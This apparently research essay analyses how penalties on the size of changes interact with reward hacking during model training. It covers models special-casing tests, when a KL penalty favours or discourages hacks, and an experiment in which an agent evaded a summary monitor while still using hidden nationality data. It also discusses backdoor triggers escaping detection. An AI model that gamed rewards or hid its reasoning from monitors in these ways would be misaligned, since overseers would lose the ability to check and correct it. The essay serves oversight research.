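No group that trained models to make small edits seems to have measured how often those models special-case tests. The closest figures come from Zhu and colleagues. When they trained a model to imitate reference repairs and tested it on new kinds of bugs, 21.3% of its passing repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference did. Across all their training methods, the share was 8.5%. We can't tell from these counts alone whether the shorter repairs are good fixes or leave bugs that the tests miss.

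GPT-5.5 also labeled 8,195 passing repairs by five leading models that had no special training for small edits. It found altered outputs or side effects in only 1.6% of the 2,644 repairs that changed no more than the reference, compared with about a third of the largest rewrites. This is reassuring about small repairs by models that weren't rewarded for making them. But the labels had no category for special cases, and half the bugs needed only a one-token fix, so a shortcut for those bugs could hardly be smaller than the correct fix.

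To test whether a heavier penalty on large edits produces more shortcuts, experimenters could choose bugs that need long repairs, give the model a few visible tests, and train it with several penalty weights. They would then compare the share of repairs at each weight that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones.

### Staying close to a reference model

Researchers have much more experience with a penalty on how far a model departs from a reference model, usually the version that existed before reinforcement learning. It limits drift between models, but it reorders strategies in a similar way. The usual objective is

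$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give the probabilities of answers under the new and reference models, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The best policy (rule for choosing answers) is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

For example, suppose the reference model uses the intended strategy 20% of the time, for a reward of 1, and a reward hack once in 10,000 attempts, for a reward of 2. Under the best policy, the hack is $0.0005\,e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the intended strategy. The intended strategy is therefore about 13 times as likely as the hack when $\beta = 0.2$, but the hack is 11 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$.

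If a model switches entirely to a strategy that the reference model uses with probability $p$, its KL divergence from the reference model is $-\ln p$. In this example, that is 1.6 for the intended strategy and 9.2 for the hack. The penalty therefore discourages hacks that the reference model rarely uses. But if the reference model already special-cases tests half the time, the penalty helps preserve that behavior.

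Experiments on summarization show why such a limit is useful. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on people's preferences and optimized summaries against it with different penalty weights. Moderate optimization produced summaries that people preferred. With weaker penalties, the predicted reward kept rising but people liked the summaries less.

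Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one reward model in place of the human judge and trained another to imitate it. As a model optimized against the imitation moved away from its starting point, the judge's score rose and then fell. A KL penalty acted much like stopping the training early. It limited how far optimization went, but at a given distance from the starting model it didn't improve the judge's score, so in these experiments it didn't steer training toward better strategies.

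A policy can also exploit a rare but extreme reward error while its KL divergence from the reference stays small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors in the reward have a heavy enough tail, meaning that enormous errors are not too rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference and being no more useful than it. For example, suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference and mistakenly receives a reward of 1,000. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08.

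The size of a change in action probabilities is also a poor measure of its consequences. For example, an agent might pay a company's invoices and write emails about them. The reference agent redirects all payments to a new account with a probability of 0.1%. If the trained agent becomes certain to do so, this adds 6.9 to the KL divergence. Slightly rewording 1,000 harmless emails adds 0.05 for each email, or 50 in total.

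Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalizing changes in how often an agent reaches each state of the world and takes each action there. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_s \frac{(\mu(s)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s))^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s)},$$

where $\mu(s)$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}(s)$ are the shares of time the new and reference agents spend in situation $s$. If the reference agent spends 0.1% of its time in a world with redirected payments and the new agent spends all its time there, $\chi^2$ is 999. Rewording an email matters little if situations are defined in a way that ignores the wording.

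This divergence also supports a guarantee. Rescale the true reward and the training reward so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference agent, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The true reward then equals $\rho$ times the training reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder with a standard deviation of at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new agent can lower the average remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

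$$\text{true gain} \ge \rho \times \text{training gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a training gain of 2 and a $\chi^2$ of 4, the true gain is at least 0.4. If $\chi^2$ is 9, the bound falls to −0.2 and no longer rules out harm. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a closely related bound. In four realistic settings, their penalty limited reward hacking better than a penalty on action probabilities. Designers still have to choose which features of the world define a situation, and estimating how often an agent reaches each situation is harder than comparing action probabilities.

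### The pull of the starting model

Reinforcement learning can favor solutions close to the starting model even without an explicit penalty. *RL's Razor* found that on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, tends toward the solutions to a new task that have the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Supervised training can end much further away because it teaches the model to imitate whatever examples it is given.

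Suppose a model solves a problem properly in 20% of attempts, uses a shortcut that also earns full reward in 1%, and fails in 79%. If training removes the failures and keeps the successes in their original proportions, the model solves the problem properly about 95% of the time and uses the shortcut about 5% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting model is then $-\ln 0.21$, or 1.56, the smallest possible for a model that always succeeds. Supervised training on examples of the shortcut would give a divergence of 4.6.

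In a small image experiment, *RL's Razor* also trained a model with supervision on answers chosen to minimize divergence from the starting model. That model forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, so closeness to the starting model seems to matter more than the training method. This closeness helps an overseer if the starting model mostly behaves well. It does not protect against a shortcut the starting model already tends to take, and training can still lead the model to adopt a shortcut that earns more reward than the proper solution.

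Limits on how a model may change can also block improvements. Zhu and colleagues repeated their training for small edits using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a restricted correction to them. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions each weight matrix can change in. At rank 1, the tightest limit, the model kept more of its earlier tendency to over-edit. Its average excess edit distance was 0.166, close to the 0.189 they got when they trained all the weights for correctness alone. The distance fell to 0.087 at rank 16 and 0.051 at rank 64, which was about the same as when they trained all the weights with the edit penalty.

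### Small changes that carry the decision

Penalizing what an overseer can see may teach a system to move important information elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues built a test in which an agent summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In their artificial data, the applicant's nationality predicted repayment perfectly, while cash flow predicted it in only 70% of cases. A strong language model monitored the summaries and penalized those that mentioned nationality or made it possible to infer.

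With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent made nearly perfect decisions and still got past the monitor. Changing an applicant's nationality sharply reduced its performance, which confirmed that the agent was using nationality. An agent trained with MONA on the same rewards reached about 70%, the level possible without nationality. Because MONA ignores an action's later consequences, the agent had no incentive to hide anything in the summary.

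This experiment penalized content, not the size of a change, so it doesn't show that a change penalty would cause the same behavior. But limiting size leaves plenty of room for information. Consider a hidden state with 4,096 entries of typical size 1, and an update 1% as long as the state. If later layers can read each entry through random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives

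$$\frac{4096}{2}\log_2(1+1) = 2048 \text{ bits}.$$

A yes-or-no decision takes just one bit, so a penalty strong enough to remove that bit would probably destroy most of the model's useful computation first.

Training a model to make small changes can also make the size of a change unreliable as a warning sign. Before training with their penalty, Min and colleagues could see a trigger's effect as a disruption between layers. A model that has learned to avoid such disruptions might still act on a trigger, and an overseer looking for disruptions would miss it. Researchers who use a change penalty in training therefore need a separate test for the unwanted behavior, such as altering information that shouldn't affect the decision and checking whether it does.
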